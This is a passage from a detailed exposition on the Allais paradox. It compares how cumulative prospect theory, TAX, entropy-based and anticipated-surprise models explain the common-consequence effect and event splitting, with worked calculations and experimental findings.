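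This is a fair defence of cumulative prospect theory as a tool for economists, who need a tractable model in which more money is better. It is a much weaker defence of the theory as an explanation of the Allais paradox. If the amount of weighting depends on the display, then the explanation has to include why the display matters, which cumulative prospect theory leaves out.

### Does rank matter at all?

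The cumulative rule itself is also disputed. If a prize's weight does not depend on its rank, the terms that would cancel when an event is split no longer do, so splitting can change a gamble's value unless the weighting curve is a straight line.

The economists Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested this with three-prize gambles. One prize, Y, was $24 with a probability of 0.3, and another, Z, was $18. They raised Y by $5 and asked how large a cut in Z would leave the person as well off as before. The size of the cut measures the weight on Y relative to Z. Then they changed the third prize, X, from an amount above Y to one between Y and Z. This made Y the best prize instead of the second best and changed nothing else about Y or Z.

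Under the cumulative rule, whether X is better than Y should matter a great deal. When X has a probability of 0.4, the 1992 formula gives Y a weight of 0.16 if X is the better prize and 0.32 if it isn't. Bernheim and Sprenger calculated that, across their gambles, moving X above Y should shrink the acceptable cut by 22% to 46%. The observed changes ranged from −3% to +3%, and the researchers could rule out changes larger than 7% with 95% confidence.

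A straight weighting curve would also explain this. But when the probabilities in the same tasks changed and the ranks did not, the weighting curve showed clear curvature. Its average slope was about 19% lower between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. People seemed to weight probabilities unevenly regardless of rank.

That would favour the original 1979 style of weighting, but a further experiment went against it too. Bernheim and Sprenger took a gamble with a chance p of winning X and divided that chance between two prizes, one slightly above X and one slightly below. If each branch is weighted by its own probability, the divided gamble should be worth noticeably more, since small probabilities get too much weight. The cumulative rule implies almost no change. People valued the divided gamble less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because these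 are harder to understand, and that the appeal of a sure thing is a special case of this dislike.

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) quickly defended rank dependence, arguing that the experiment had captured rules of thumb and not preferences. Wakker (2023) adds that the differences at stake were a few dollars, too little to be worth careful thought, and that the layout encouraged people to ignore the prize X that both options shared. In an earlier experiment that Wakker ran with Enrico Diecidue and Marcel Zeelenberg, the differences were at least €20 and the main findings supported rank dependence, though some weights changed when ranks had not. Wakker also points out that weighting without ranks gives absurd results for gambles with many prizes. It values a gamble with 99 different prizes, all barely above 1 and each with a 1% chance, at 6.9, over six times its best prize. He counts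 three papers that mainly find a dislike of many outcomes, nine that mainly find the opposite and five that find about as much of each.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, responded to criticisms of the experimental design by running seven new versions with about 700 online participants. They added pictures of the gambles and practice draws, and cut the number of decisions in most versions to nine. Some versions multiplied the prizes by 4 or 16, and in some questions the two options had no prize in common, so participants had no shared prize to ignore. In the pooled data from all seven versions, the acceptable cut changed by 3% or less as the rank of X changed.

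Wakker objected that the new versions mostly raised the prizes and not the differences between the options. Only one version with real payment raised the difference, from $5 to $20, and Wakker saw a hint of rank dependence there. The hint is there, but it goes in the opposite direction from what an inverse-S curve predicts. People accepted a cut about 15% larger when X was the best prize, while the 1992 formula predicts a cut roughly half as large. Wakker noted that Birnbaum and others had already found weights moving in this direction, and regarded that as a more serious violation than finding no movement.

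The strongest remaining argument for the cumulative rule, that it has no workable replacement, is debatable for small gambles. Wakker accepts that some studies, including Gonzalez and Wu (2022), *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory*, have found that weighting without ranks does just as well for choices between gambles with up to about four outcomes. Allais's gambles have at most three outcomes. Kellen and colleagues compared cumulative prospect theory with the TAX model and with a model in which people repeatedly sample a gamble's outcomes in their minds. The sampling model gave the best account of a large and varied set of choices.

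The latest exchange moved the argument back towards grouping. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (2024), Wakker admits to having overlooked that the test for curvature did not rely on the utility estimates that the 2023 criticism had attacked. Wakker still denies that the finding is new, and calls it an indirect form of event splitting, because if weights ignore rank but respond unevenly to probability, two events must have a different total weight when they lead to the same prize than when they lead to different ones. Wakker agrees that the finding violates cumulative prospect theory.

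## How can giving each branch its own weight produce the effect?

If a person weights each branch of a gamble by a curved function of that branch's own probability, an 11% chance of $1 million generally won't get the same weight as a 10% chance and a 1% chance of $1 million combined. Merging branches then changes the gamble's value to that person, and the usual wording of Allais's problem merges branches that canonical split form keeps separate. Several theories explain the common-consequence effect this way, but they set the weights differently, so they predict different results when an experimenter splits the branches again.

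### Prospect theory without its editing rules

The simplest of these theories multiplies the value of each prize by the weight of its probability and adds up the results:

V = w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)v(xₙ)

The psychologist Ward Edwards used a formula like this in the 1950s. Tversky had been a student of Edwards, and he and Kahneman made it the core of their 1979 theory. According to Birnbaum, researchers now sometimes call the formula "stripped" prospect theory when they apply it without the editing rules.

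The curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 can serve as w. It gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055, a 10% chance 0.186, an 11% chance 0.195 and an 89% chance 0.699. The 10% and 1% chances have a combined weight of 0.241, compared with 0.195 for the merged 11% chance. A sure $1 million has a weight of 1 as a single branch, but a total weight of 0.940 when split into 89%, 10% and 1%. So merging makes the safe option less attractive in the low pair and more attractive in the high pair, and both changes push people towards Allais's pattern.

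If $0 has a value of 0, $1 million has a value of 1, and $5 million has a value of R, then the safe option is preferred in the high pair when 0.186R + 0.699 is less than 1, which means R is below 1.62. The risky option is preferred in the low pair when 0.186R is more than 0.195, which means R is above 1.05. Anyone whose R is between 1.05 and 1.62 therefore shows the effect.

The effect disappears in canonical split form because both choices depend on whether 0.186R is more than 0.241, which happens when R is above 1.30. Someone with an R of 1.2 now chooses the safe option twice, changing their answer in the low pair, as Savage did. Someone with an R of 1.4 chooses the risky option twice, changing their answer in the high pair.

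Birnbaum illustrates an awkward consequence of this theory with a choice between two gambles. One offers a 98% chance of $98, a 1% chance of $99 and a 1% chance of $100. The other offers equal chances of $101 and $102, so even its worst prize is larger than the first gamble's best. With the 1992 curve, the three branches of the inferior gamble have a total weight of 0.98 and the two branches of the better one only 0.84, so the formula gives the inferior gamble a higher value. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people would not choose this way, and added editing rules to prevent such predictions.

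### Why the order of editing matters

A person can simplify the options by combination, which merges branches with the same prize, or by cancellation, which deletes a branch that both options share. Using either one can create or remove opportunities to use the other, so the prediction can depend on which one the person applies first.

If a person with an R of 1.4 faces Allais's problem in split form and cancels first, the shared 89% branch disappears from both pairs. In each pair, the safer option is then a 10% and a 1% chance of $1 million, and the risky option is a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Combination turns the two chances of $1 million into one 11% chance, with a value of 0.195. The risky option has a value of 0.261, so the person chooses it in both pairs.

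If the same person first combines branches with equal prizes, the three $1 million branches in the high pair become a sure $1 million, and the two $0 branches in the low pair become a 90% chance of nothing. The options no longer have an identical branch to cancel. The person now chooses the safe option in the high pair, by 1 to 0.96, and the risky option in the low pair, by 0.261 to 0.195. The common-consequence effect returns even though the prizes, weights and rules are the same.

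In the usual merged wording, there is nothing to cancel or combine, so original prospect theory predicts the effect whichever rule comes first. The two rules together remove the effect only if people cancel before they combine, and in the merged wording people would first have to split the overlapping branches in their heads. According to Birnbaum and colleagues, Kahneman and Tversky intended the opposite order, with people merging a gamble's branches before they evaluate it or compare it with another. On that reading, original prospect theory predicts the effect in both wordings, as cumulative prospect theory does. Without a fixed order, the theory is consistent with an effect that survives splitting or one that disappears.

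### The TAX model

Birnbaum's TAX model needs no editing rules. It grew out of work in the 1970s on how people combine good and bad information. For example, people rate someone described as "sincere and mean" below neutral, closer to the worse trait. In the model, people similarly shift attention from a gamble's better prizes to its worse ones.

With the parameters that researchers usually use, the calculation has four steps:

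1. Rank the n branches from the best prize to the worst.
2. Raise each branch's probability to the power 0.7 to get its starting weight, t(p) = p^0.7.
3. Move 1/(n + 1) of each branch's starting weight to every branch ranked below it.
4. Multiply each final weight by its prize in dollars, add the results, and divide by the total weight.

In symbols, the final weight of the branch in position i is

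Wᵢ = t(pᵢ) × [1 − (n − i)/(n + 1)] + [t(p₁) + … + t(pᵢ₋₁)]/(n + 1)

The full model multiplies every transfer by a parameter δ, which is 1 here, and can use a curved utility function instead of dollar amounts. In a gamble with an even chance of $100 or nothing, the better branch gets a third of the weight and the worse branch two thirds, so the gamble is worth $33. TAX can therefore explain caution without assuming that people value each extra dollar less than the last.

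The last step makes the value a weighted average, so it can never be above the best prize or below the worst. This rules out the absurd preference for the $98–$100 gamble. It also keeps the value of a sure $1 million the same when it is split into three branches, whereas in stripped prospect theory the split lowers its value.

### Working through the marble gambles

Consider the safe option in the merged $2 pair, a 20% chance of $40 and an 80% chance of $2. The starting weights are 0.2^0.7 = 0.324 and 0.8^0.7 = 0.855. With two branches, a third of the $40 branch's weight, or 0.108, moves to the $2 branch. The final weights are 0.216 and 0.963, and the value is

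(0.216 × 40 + 0.963 × 2) / 1.180 = $8.96

The same calculation, from the published formula, reproduces the TAX values given earlier for all eight gambles and shows the weights behind them:

| | Safe: share of weight on its better prize | Safe: value | Risky: share of weight on its better prize | Risky: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 pair, merged | 18.3% | $8.96 | 11.8% | $13.32 |
| $2 pair, split | 23.9% | $11.07 | 8.0% | $9.63 |
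| $98 pair, split | 34.1% | $59.77 | 63.1% | $62.55 |
| $98 pair, merged | 48.3% | $68.04 | 54.9% | $54.68 |

The effect reverses in split form because splitting a branch gives its prize a larger share of the total weight. Raising probabilities to the power 0.7 gives small ones relatively more weight, so two 10% branches start with a combined weight of 0.399, compared with 0.324 for one 20% branch. Splitting the best branch therefore helps a gamble, and splitting the worst hurts it.

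Splitting the $2 branch also changes the transfers of weight. In the merged risky option of the $2 pair, the $98 branch loses a third of its weight to the single $2 branch. When the $2 branch is split in two, the $98 branch loses a quarter of its weight to each piece, or half in total, so the worse prize counts for even more.

If δ is 0, so that no weight moves, the power of 0.7 still produces the ordinary effect in the merged marble gambles, but the formula favors the same option in both split choices. The reversal requires the transfers, which put more weight on the lower prizes.

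If the other parameters stay the same, the reversal also requires a nearly linear utility function, with an exponent above about 0.87. *Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory with graphical displays of probability*, the 2008 study by Birnbaum and colleagues, treats linear utility as an approximation for small sums. It notes that two studies that fitted the model to individuals found median exponents of 0.61 and 0.41. With either exponent, the formula still produces the effect in merged form. In split form, the safe option has the higher value in both choices, so the effect disappears but does not reverse.

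Other choices need more curvature than that. *Entropic Decision Making* (Rebei, 2020) compares a 90% chance of $10 with a 10% chance of $90. Both pay $9 on average, and most people prefer the 90% chance. TAX with linear utility values them at $5.49 and $10.61, so it predicts the opposite. With the other parameters unchanged, TAX predicts the common preference only if the utility exponent is below 0.70. No single exponent gets both problems right, so the usual parameters are only a rough guide to choices about small prizes.

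### Allais's own prizes

Allais raised the shared prize only to the middle of the three prizes, and for that change TAX makes a different prediction. The formula gives the following ranges of R, again the value of $5 million relative to $1 million, in which a person shows the common-consequence effect:

| Theory | Usual wording | Canonical split form |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory (1992 curve) | 1.05 to 1.47 | 1.05 to 1.47 |
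| Stripped prospect theory (1992 curve) | 1.05 to 1.62 | None |
| TAX | 1.06 to 4.21 | 1.80 to 4.21 |

TAX allows the effect for a much wider range of people than either version of prospect theory because it gives so much weight to the worst branch. Both of those versions allow it only for people to whom $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million. In the risky option of the high pair, the 1% chance of nothing has a starting weight of only 0.04, but it gains a quarter of the weight of each of the two better branches and ends up with 28% of the total.

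Because of the same mechanism, *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* attributes TAX's explanation mainly to the transfers. The calculation supports this, since without the transfers the effect appears only when R is between 1.06 and 1.20. Splitting doesn't reverse the effect in Allais's own problem for any value of R. If R is between 1.06 and 1.80, the person chooses the safe option in both split pairs, and if R is between 1.80 and 4.21, the effect remains.

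A weight of 28% on a 1% chance may be too high. With the usual parameters, TAX values a 99% chance of $200 at $128, while the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment valued it at $188. Under TAX, even a tiny chance of nothing gets about a third of the weight in a two-branch gamble, if the person notices that branch. This helps the model explain the appeal of a sure thing, but the model seems to exaggerate that appeal.

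The divisor n + 1 may also be wrong. *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* tested it by splitting the best and worst branches of a gamble equally. For example, an even chance of $98 or $2 becomes four 25% branches, two with each prize. Under the usual formula, this lowers the gamble's value from $34.00 to $30.80, but the 211 students' choices hardly changed. With n as the divisor, this double split would leave the value unchanged. However, the experiment included many such questions, so students may have learned to recognise the two forms as equivalent.

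Wakker also objects that any theory in which splitting changes value can predict that people will prefer a plainly worse gamble. TAX does predict this. One of Birnbaum's examples compares an urn with 90 tickets for $96, 5 for $14 and 5 for $12 with an urn that has 85 tickets for $96, 5 for $90 and 10 for $12. The first urn is better, because its chance of winning at least any given amount is never lower and sometimes higher. Under TAX, however, the first urn is worth $46 and the second $63. Birnbaum and Navarrete found that about 70% of undergraduates chose the worse urn, so this prediction may be an advantage if TAX is meant to describe behaviour, even though it looks like a defect in a theory of rational choice.

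### Entropy and the dislike of gambling

A related approach leaves probabilities unweighted and adds a term for the gamble's structure. J. R. Meginniss proposed this version in the 1970s:

U = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) + βH

H is the entropy of the gamble, −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ), which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is zero for a sure thing. The parameter β measures how much a person likes or dislikes that spread, apart from the prizes.

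*Utility of gambling I* (2008) derives a more general form from conditions on preferences, with a term that depends on the events and the weights a person gives them. In *Utility of gambling II* (2008), Luce, Ng and colleagues obtain the sum of a weighted utility term and an entropy term, which they report can accommodate the Allais paradox and most of Birnbaum's data. *Utility of Gambling When Events Are Valued* adds a term for the value of the events themselves.

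In Meginniss's formula, entropy can produce the effect. In the high pair, the safe option has an entropy of 0 and the risky option 0.380. In the low pair, the safe option has 0.347 and the risky option 0.325. If β is negative, the entropy term lowers the value of the risky option much more than that of the safe option in the high pair, and lowers the value of the safe option slightly more in the low pair. A person who is close to indifferent on expected utility alone will then choose the safe option in the high pair and the risky option in the low pair. With a positive β, the formula could only produce the opposite switch, which fits Rebei's remark that Meginniss needed a negative β to explain the paradox.

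Splitting matters because it changes the list of probabilities. In canonical split form, both options in a pair have the same list, so their entropies are equal and cancel out. Meginniss's formula then gives the same choices as expected utility, so the effect disappears.

The formula also implies that splitting a sure thing makes it less attractive when β is negative, whereas TAX predicts no change. *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form* reports that splitting a sure $40 into three branches barely changed the share of people choosing it. Similar numbers of people switched toward it and away from it, so neither prediction describes everyone.

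### How well TAX fits individual choices

In their 2008 study, Birnbaum and colleagues fixed the usual TAX parameters in advance and correctly predicted all but two of the majority choices. This is a demanding test, but it covers only majority choices in a small set of specially designed gambles. Kellen and colleagues instead fitted the models to each person's choices across a much more varied set of gambles. Their 55 participants in Basel each made 313 choices, with amounts ranging from a loss of 1,000 Swiss francs to a gain of 1,000.

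TAX fitted better than cumulative prospect theory for 49 of the 55 people, after a penalty for flexibility. In the problems that test Birnbaum's paradoxes, the correlation between predicted and observed choice shares was 0.69 for TAX and 0.10 for cumulative prospect theory. The advantage was much smaller in an earlier experiment that used only two-branch gambles, for which the theories make similar predictions. TAX did better for 56% of people in that experiment.

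The best model overall, for 44 of the 55 people, was an extended version of decision field theory, the sampling model mentioned earlier. With probability φ, people sample an outcome according to its stated probability, and otherwise they ignore the probabilities and pick any branch at random. In a gamble with n branches, the average weight of a branch is therefore

φp + (1 − φ)/n

A random draw among the branches also gives each branch its own weight. Splitting the best branch gives it more entries in the draw, which raises the gamble's value, while splitting the worst branch lowers the value.

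For gains, the average estimate of φ was 0.64. At that value, the 1% chance of nothing in Allais's high pair gets a weight of 0.13, and the effect appears when R is between 1.03 and 1.69. In split form, matching branches have the same weight in both options, so the effect disappears.

The estimates for TAX itself were further from Birnbaum's. For gains, the average δ was −0.12, so a little weight moved from worse branches to better ones, whereas the usual parameters move a lot of weight the other way. The average exponents were 0.66 for probability and 0.43 for money. With these three values, the TAX formula still produces the effect in the merged marble gambles, but it predicts the safe option in both split choices.

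Kellen and colleagues checked whether their gambles could reveal the transfer. They simulated choices by people with known values of δ and fitted the model to those choices. The estimates were close to the true values, so a large transfer should have been visible. Kellen and colleagues couldn't say why their experimental estimates differed from Birnbaum's, but suggested that δ may depend on the design of the experiment.

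The comparison is limited because the 313 problems included no tests of restricted branch independence, the property that the transfer in TAX allows people to violate. The sampling model satisfies that property apart from small changes in how consistently people choose, and Kellen and colleagues accept that it can't explain the violations others have found. They suggest changing the model so that people sample a gamble's worse outcomes more often, which would bring back something like the extra attention to bad prizes that Birnbaum proposed.

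## How can setting unlikely outcomes apart produce the effect?

Stripped prospect theory and TAX both explain the common-consequence effect by the weight people put on each branch. *A multi-stage anticipated surprise model with dynamic expectation for economic decision-making* (Chan and Toyoizumi, 2024) leaves every probability unchanged. Its model, first described in a 2021 preprint by the same researchers, values a gamble by the surprises a person imagines while thinking it through. Setting the unlikely outcomes apart changes what the person expects at each point, and therefore how surprising each outcome would be.

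### Surprise as the measure of a gamble

The person starts from the gamble's expected value, E₀, which is the average of its prizes weighted by their probabilities. The surprise of a prize x is the gap z = x − E₀. It is positive if the prize is better than the average and negative if it is worse. A surprise function, d, gives each gap a value:

d(z) = f(z) if z is zero or more

d(z) = −k × f(|z|) if z is negative

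The function f is convex, which means that it gets steeper as the gap grows, so one large surprise counts for more than two surprises of half the size. The number k, which is greater than 1, makes a disappointment count for more than a pleasant surprise of the same size. If the person takes in the whole gamble at once, its value is the average surprise:

S = p₁d(x₁ − E₀) + p₂d(x₂ − E₀) + … + pₙd(xₙ − E₀)

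The person picks the option with the highest S.

The calculations below use f(x) = x^1.5 and k = 2.5, values from one of Chan and Toyoizumi's illustrations. A coin flip to win or lose $10 has an expected value of 0, so both surprises have a size of 10, and f(10) ≈ 31.6. The flip scores 0.5 × 31.6 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 31.6 = −23.7. Refusing it scores 0 because a certain outcome brings no surprise, so the person refuses, as most people do.

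Prospect theory also makes losses count for more than gains, but it measures both from the person's current position. This model measures them from the gamble's own average, and its f bends the opposite way from prospect theory's value function. With these two changes, the model doesn't need a weighting curve. In this model, a long shot is attractive because winning would be a huge surprise, rather than because people overrate its probability.

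The idea comes from two findings in neuroscience. Dopamine neurons respond to the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Shortly before an animal acts, its brain also shows activity that resembles the sequence of states to come. From these findings, Chan and Toyoizumi hypothesize that people rehearse the outcomes of a choice and react in advance to the prediction errors. The findings make the hypothesis plausible, but they are not evidence for this particular formula.

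### Adding a stage

Expectations can change before the final outcome arrives. Chan and Toyoizumi illustrate this with a fan whose team is playing a weaker one. If the team falls behind halfway through, the fan is disappointed. A defeat at the end then hurts less, because the fan already partly expects it, and a late comeback is more thrilling than an easy win.

The model therefore allows intermediate states. Let pᵢ be the chance of reaching state i, Eᵢ the average of the prizes still possible from there, and pᵢⱼ the chance of then getting the prize xᵢⱼ. The value of a two-stage gamble is

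S = Σᵢ pᵢ d(Eᵢ − E₀) + Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ d(xᵢⱼ − Eᵢ)

The first sum covers the surprise of reaching each state, and the second covers the surprise of the final prize, which the person now measures from the updated average Eᵢ. The two sums are added together.

Some gambles actually take place in stages. In blackjack, a player whose cards total 16 against a dealer's 10 can take another card or stand. The chance of winning is roughly 23% either way, with a slight advantage to taking a card, yet experienced players overwhelmingly stand. A player who stands waits only for the dealer's play. A player who takes a card first finds out whether it pushes the total over 21, which loses the hand at once. If it doesn't, the chance of winning rises to about 60%, and losing after that is much more disappointing. With 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, standing scores −0.06 and taking a card scores −0.20. A theory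 based only on the final chances of winning and losing would rate the two options as nearly equal.

In Allais's problem nobody learns anything between choosing and receiving the prize, so a stage can exist only in the chooser's head. Chan and Toyoizumi argue that people routinely think about rare events separately from ordinary ones. For example, people buy insurance or make a plan that covers several disasters at once, then leave those disasters out of their daily decisions. Chan and Toyoizumi therefore suppose that a person sets the $5 million and $0 outcomes of the high pair's risky option apart from the likely $1 million.

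### The two Allais pairs

All amounts here are in millions of dollars. The unit doesn't affect the choices, because changing it multiplies every score by the same number.

In the high pair, the safe option scores 0. The risky option has an expected value of 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.39. Without grouping, the person compares every prize with 1.39. With grouping, the unlikely outcomes ($5 million at 10% and $0 at 1%) form one intermediate state with a probability of 11% and an average of 0.5/0.11 = 4.55. The person first imagines expectations rising from 1.39 to 4.55, and then either rising a little more to 5 or collapsing to 0. Each outcome adds the following to the score:

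| Outcome | Chance | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | +0.69 | +0.59 |
| $1 million | 89% | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| $0 | 1% | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Total | | +0.10 | −0.14 |

The risky option scores higher than the sure million without grouping but lower with it, so grouping makes the person switch from the gamble to the million.

Grouping lowers the value of both unlikely outcomes. The rise to $5 million comes in two steps, of 3.16 and 0.45, which together count for less than a single rise of 3.61 because f is convex. The 1% chance of nothing causes more of the change. Getting nothing is a fall of 1.39 without grouping but 4.55 with it, because the person was already imagining a probable $5 million. The good news of reaching that point makes up for only part of the extra loss.

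In the low pair, each option has only one unlikely outcome, so there is nothing to group. The safe option has an expected value of 0.11 and scores

0.11 × f(0.89) − 0.89 × 2.5 × f(0.11) = 0.092 − 0.081 = 0.01

The risky option has an expected value of 0.50 and scores

0.10 × f(4.5) − 0.90 × 2.5 × f(0.5) = 0.955 − 0.795 = 0.16

The person chooses the risky option here and the safe option in the high pair, which is Allais's pattern. Without grouping, the same person would choose the risky option in both pairs.

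In the table, the 89% chance of $1 million makes the largest negative contribution, which many people would find surprising. The model treats $1 million as a small disappointment because it is less than the gamble's average of $1.39 million.

### Which values of r and k work

Chan and Toyoizumi compared the scores for many functions of the form f(x) = x^r. The model matches the usual choices in both pairs only if k is below 3 and r is between 1 and 2, or if both are very large, and many combinations within these limits fail. If k is 2.5, r has to be between about 1.41 and 1.67. Below that range the person chooses the safe option in the low pair too, and above it the person chooses the risky option in the high pair. If r is 1.5, k has to be between about 2.1 and 3.0.

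The effect in this problem depends almost entirely on grouping. With k at 2.5 and no grouping, it appears only when r is within about 0.01 of 1.42.

The model doesn't need grouping to explain every version of the problem. In the first choice of Kahneman and Tversky's 2,400 problem, the risky option's best surprise is a gain of about 90, and its worst is a fall of about 2,400. Because f is convex, the 1% chance of that fall outweighs everything else, and the person takes the sure 2,400 whether or not they group anything. With k at 2.5, the model also gives the usual risky answer in the second choice if r is about 1.53 or more, though only by a tiny margin. So the surprise function alone can produce the common-consequence effect in this model when the larger prize is only slightly more than the sure amount. Allais's larger prize, at five times the sure amount, is so tempting that the model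 needs grouping to make people refuse the gamble.

### When grouping changes a gamble's value

The difference between the grouped and ungrouped scores has a simple form. Let G be the group of outcomes that the person sets apart, and E_G the average prize within it. An outcome outside the group adds the same amount either way, because once the person has imagined it, nothing further can happen. An outcome inside the group adds pᵢd(xᵢ − E₀) without grouping. With grouping it adds one surprise for reaching the group, pᵢd(E_G − E₀), and another for the prize itself, pᵢd(xᵢ − E_G). Subtracting gives

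grouped S − ungrouped S = Σ pᵢ [d(E_G − E₀) + d(xᵢ − E_G) − d(xᵢ − E₀)]

where the sum covers only the outcomes in G. The bracket compares a journey in two steps, from E₀ to E_G to the prize, with a single leap from E₀ to the prize.

The sum is always zero in three cases:

- All the prizes in the group are equal. Then every xᵢ is the same as E_G, the second step has no length, and the first step is identical to the leap. A group with one outcome is an example.
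- The group is the whole gamble. Then E_G equals E₀, and the first step has no length.
- The surprise function d is a straight line. Then the surprises of the two steps add up to the surprise of the leap. This requires k to be 1 as well as a straight f, because any larger k puts a bend in d at zero.

In other cases the sum is zero only by coincidence, and its sign depends on the directions of the steps. When both steps go the same way, together they have less effect than a single step covering the same distance, so grouping weakens both the disappointment of a very bad outcome and the pleasure of a very good one. When the steps go in opposite directions, the person feels a gain and a loss that would otherwise have partly cancelled out.

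Of Allais's four gambles, only the risky option in the high pair has two unlikely outcomes with different prizes. The formula therefore explains why grouping affects only that gamble.

In this model, splitting a branch (the reverse of coalescing) changes a gamble's score only if it changes which outcomes the person groups together. Dividing the 10% chance of $5 million into two 5% chances leaves both in the unlikely group, so the score stays the same. In stripped prospect theory and TAX, almost any split changes a gamble's value.

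### A problem where grouping favors the risky option

Chan and Toyoizumi accept that cumulative prospect theory and regret theory can produce Allais's pattern with suitable parameters, so the pattern alone is not much support for their model. They therefore turn to a problem that cumulative prospect theory cannot explain, from an experiment that Birnbaum reported in 2008. People chose between urns of colored balls, where the color determined the prize:

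| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Merged form | 85%: $100; 15%: $50 | 95%: $100; 5%: $7 |
| Split form | 85%: $100; 10%: $50; 5%: $50 | 85%: $100; 10%: $100; 5%: $7 |

Each urn in the split form is the same gamble as the one above it, but most people chose the safe urn in the merged form and the risky urn in the split form.

In the model, the safe urn scores −86.4 in both forms, with amounts in dollars, because its two unlikely outcomes both pay $50. The merged risky urn has a single unlikely outcome and scores −94.3, so the person chooses the safe urn. In the split form, the 10% chance of $100 counts as unlikely and is grouped with the 5% chance of $7. The average payoff is $69 in that group and $95.35 in the whole gamble.

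Grouping now works in the opposite direction from Allais's problem, because the group is worse than the gamble's average. The fall to $7 comes in two steps, of 26 and 62, which together hurt less than one fall of 88, so the contribution of the $7 outcome rises from −103.8 to −77.9. The contribution of the 10% chance of $100 falls from +1.0 to −16.6, because the person imagines bad news before the good news. The risky urn's total score is −86.0, just above the safe urn's −86.4, so the person switches to the risky urn.

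The model gets this right by only half a point. Chan and Toyoizumi find that it fits this problem only if k is below 3 and r is between 1 and 3. They report that it fits both this problem and Allais's when k is roughly 2 to 3 and r is roughly 1.2 to 1.8, and speculate that most people have values in that region. With k at 2.5, r has to be between about 1.44 and 1.67 to fit both.

The example counts against cumulative prospect theory, but it doesn't favor this model over TAX, which predicts the same switch. With its usual parameters, TAX values the safe urn at $75.70 and the risky one at $62.00 in the merged form. In the split form, it values the safe urn at $68.40 and the risky one at $69.70, which is also a small margin.

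### Predictions for split versions of Allais's problem

Chan and Toyoizumi don't discuss what should happen when an experimenter splits the low pair, so the predictions in this part are calculated from their formula. The predictions depend on the assumption that people group the outcomes that look unlikely on the page and do not first merge branches with the same prize. The explanation of the urn problem requires the same assumption.

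Suppose that both options in the low pair appear in canonical split form, with branches of 10%, 1% and 89%. The safe option's two unlikely branches both pay $1 million, so grouping leaves its score at 0.01. The risky option now has a 10% chance of $5 million and a separate 1% chance of nothing. These form a group with an average of 4.55, as in the high pair, and the 1% chance of nothing becomes a fall from 4.55. The score is

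0.11 × f(4.05) + 0.10 × f(0.45) − 0.01 × 2.5 × f(4.55) − 0.89 × 2.5 × f(0.5) = −0.10

The person now prefers the safe option in the low pair. Splitting the high pair changes nothing, because its risky option already has these three branches and its safe option still pays $1 million in every case. The common-consequence effect disappears because people change their answer in the low pair, as Savage did.

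Other splits should not have this result. Suppose the risky option has branches of 10%, 45% and 45%, with $0 on both large branches, and the safe option has branches of 5%, 6% and 89%, with $1 million on both small branches. The risky option has only one unlikely branch. The safe option has two, but their prizes are equal. Neither score changes, so the effect should survive.

| How the low pair appears | Safe option | Risky option | Predicted choice | Common-consequence effect |
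|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.01 | 0.16 | Risky | Appears |
| Both options split 10/1/89 | 0.01 | −0.10 | Safe | Disappears |
| Risky split 10/45/45, safe split 5/6/89 | 0.01 | 0.16 | Risky | Appears |

Experimenters have tested a 10/45/45 split of this kind. With its usual parameters, TAX predicts that this split should weaken the effect even more than canonical split form does, whereas the surprise model implies that it should leave the effect unchanged. In canonical split form, TAX predicts the risky choice only for people who value $5 million at more than 1.80 times as much as $1 million. For the 10/45/45 and 5/6/89 split, that threshold rises to 2.24.

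The prediction that canonical split form removes the effect depends on r, so it is less firm than the table suggests. With k at 2.5, it holds for r between 1.41 and about 1.59. For r between 1.59 and 1.67, the risky option in the split low pair is still better, so the effect remains. If people differ in r, an experiment should find a much smaller effect in split form, but not necessarily none.

The model also makes predictions for the marble gambles, where the shared prize on 80 marbles is either $2 or $98:

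| | Safe option | Risky option | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 pair, merged | −8.4 | 13.4 | Risky |
| $2 pair, split | −8.4 | −61.8 | Safe |
| $98 pair, split | −126.4 | −145.1 | Safe |
| $98 pair, merged | −126.4 | −174.0 | Safe |

In merged form, each gamble has only two outcomes, so no grouping occurs and the usual effect appears. In split form, the two 10% branches form a group, and the person chooses the safe option in both pairs. TAX with its usual parameters instead implies a reversal, in which the person chooses the risky option in the split $98 pair. The surprise model can also produce that reversal, but with r at 1.5 it needs k between about 1.2 and 1.4, and at those values the person would choose the risky option in both of Allais's own pairs.

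### No rule for what counts as unlikely

The explanation depends on which outcomes people set apart, and the model has no rule for this. In Allais's problem, a 10% chance has to count as unlikely. In the urn problem, a 10% chance of $100 has to be in a different group from an 85% chance of the same $100. The 10/45/45 prediction requires that a 45% chance not count as unlikely. If people grouped the 10% chance of $5 million with one of the 45% chances of nothing, the risky option's score would fall from 0.16 to −0.40, and the effect would disappear.

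Other ways of grouping the high pair's risky option are just as easy to imagine:

| What the person considers first | Outcomes in the group | Score of the risky option | Choice in the high pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does something other than $1 million happen? | $5 million and $0 | −0.14 | Safe |
| Do I win anything? | $5 million and $1 million | +0.07 | Risky |
| Do I miss the $5 million? | $1 million and $0 | +0.09 | Risky |
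| Nothing, because the person takes in all three outcomes at once | None | +0.10 | Risky |

Only the first grouping produces the effect, but "Do I win anything?" seems at least as natural a question about this gamble, particularly for someone worried about ending up with nothing. Chan and Toyoizumi criticise prospect theory's editing rules for leaving too much freedom in how to apply them, and their own groups leave a similar freedom. Unlike with the editing rules, though, researchers could in principle find out how people group outcomes by asking them or tracking what they look at.

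### Expected values and individual choices

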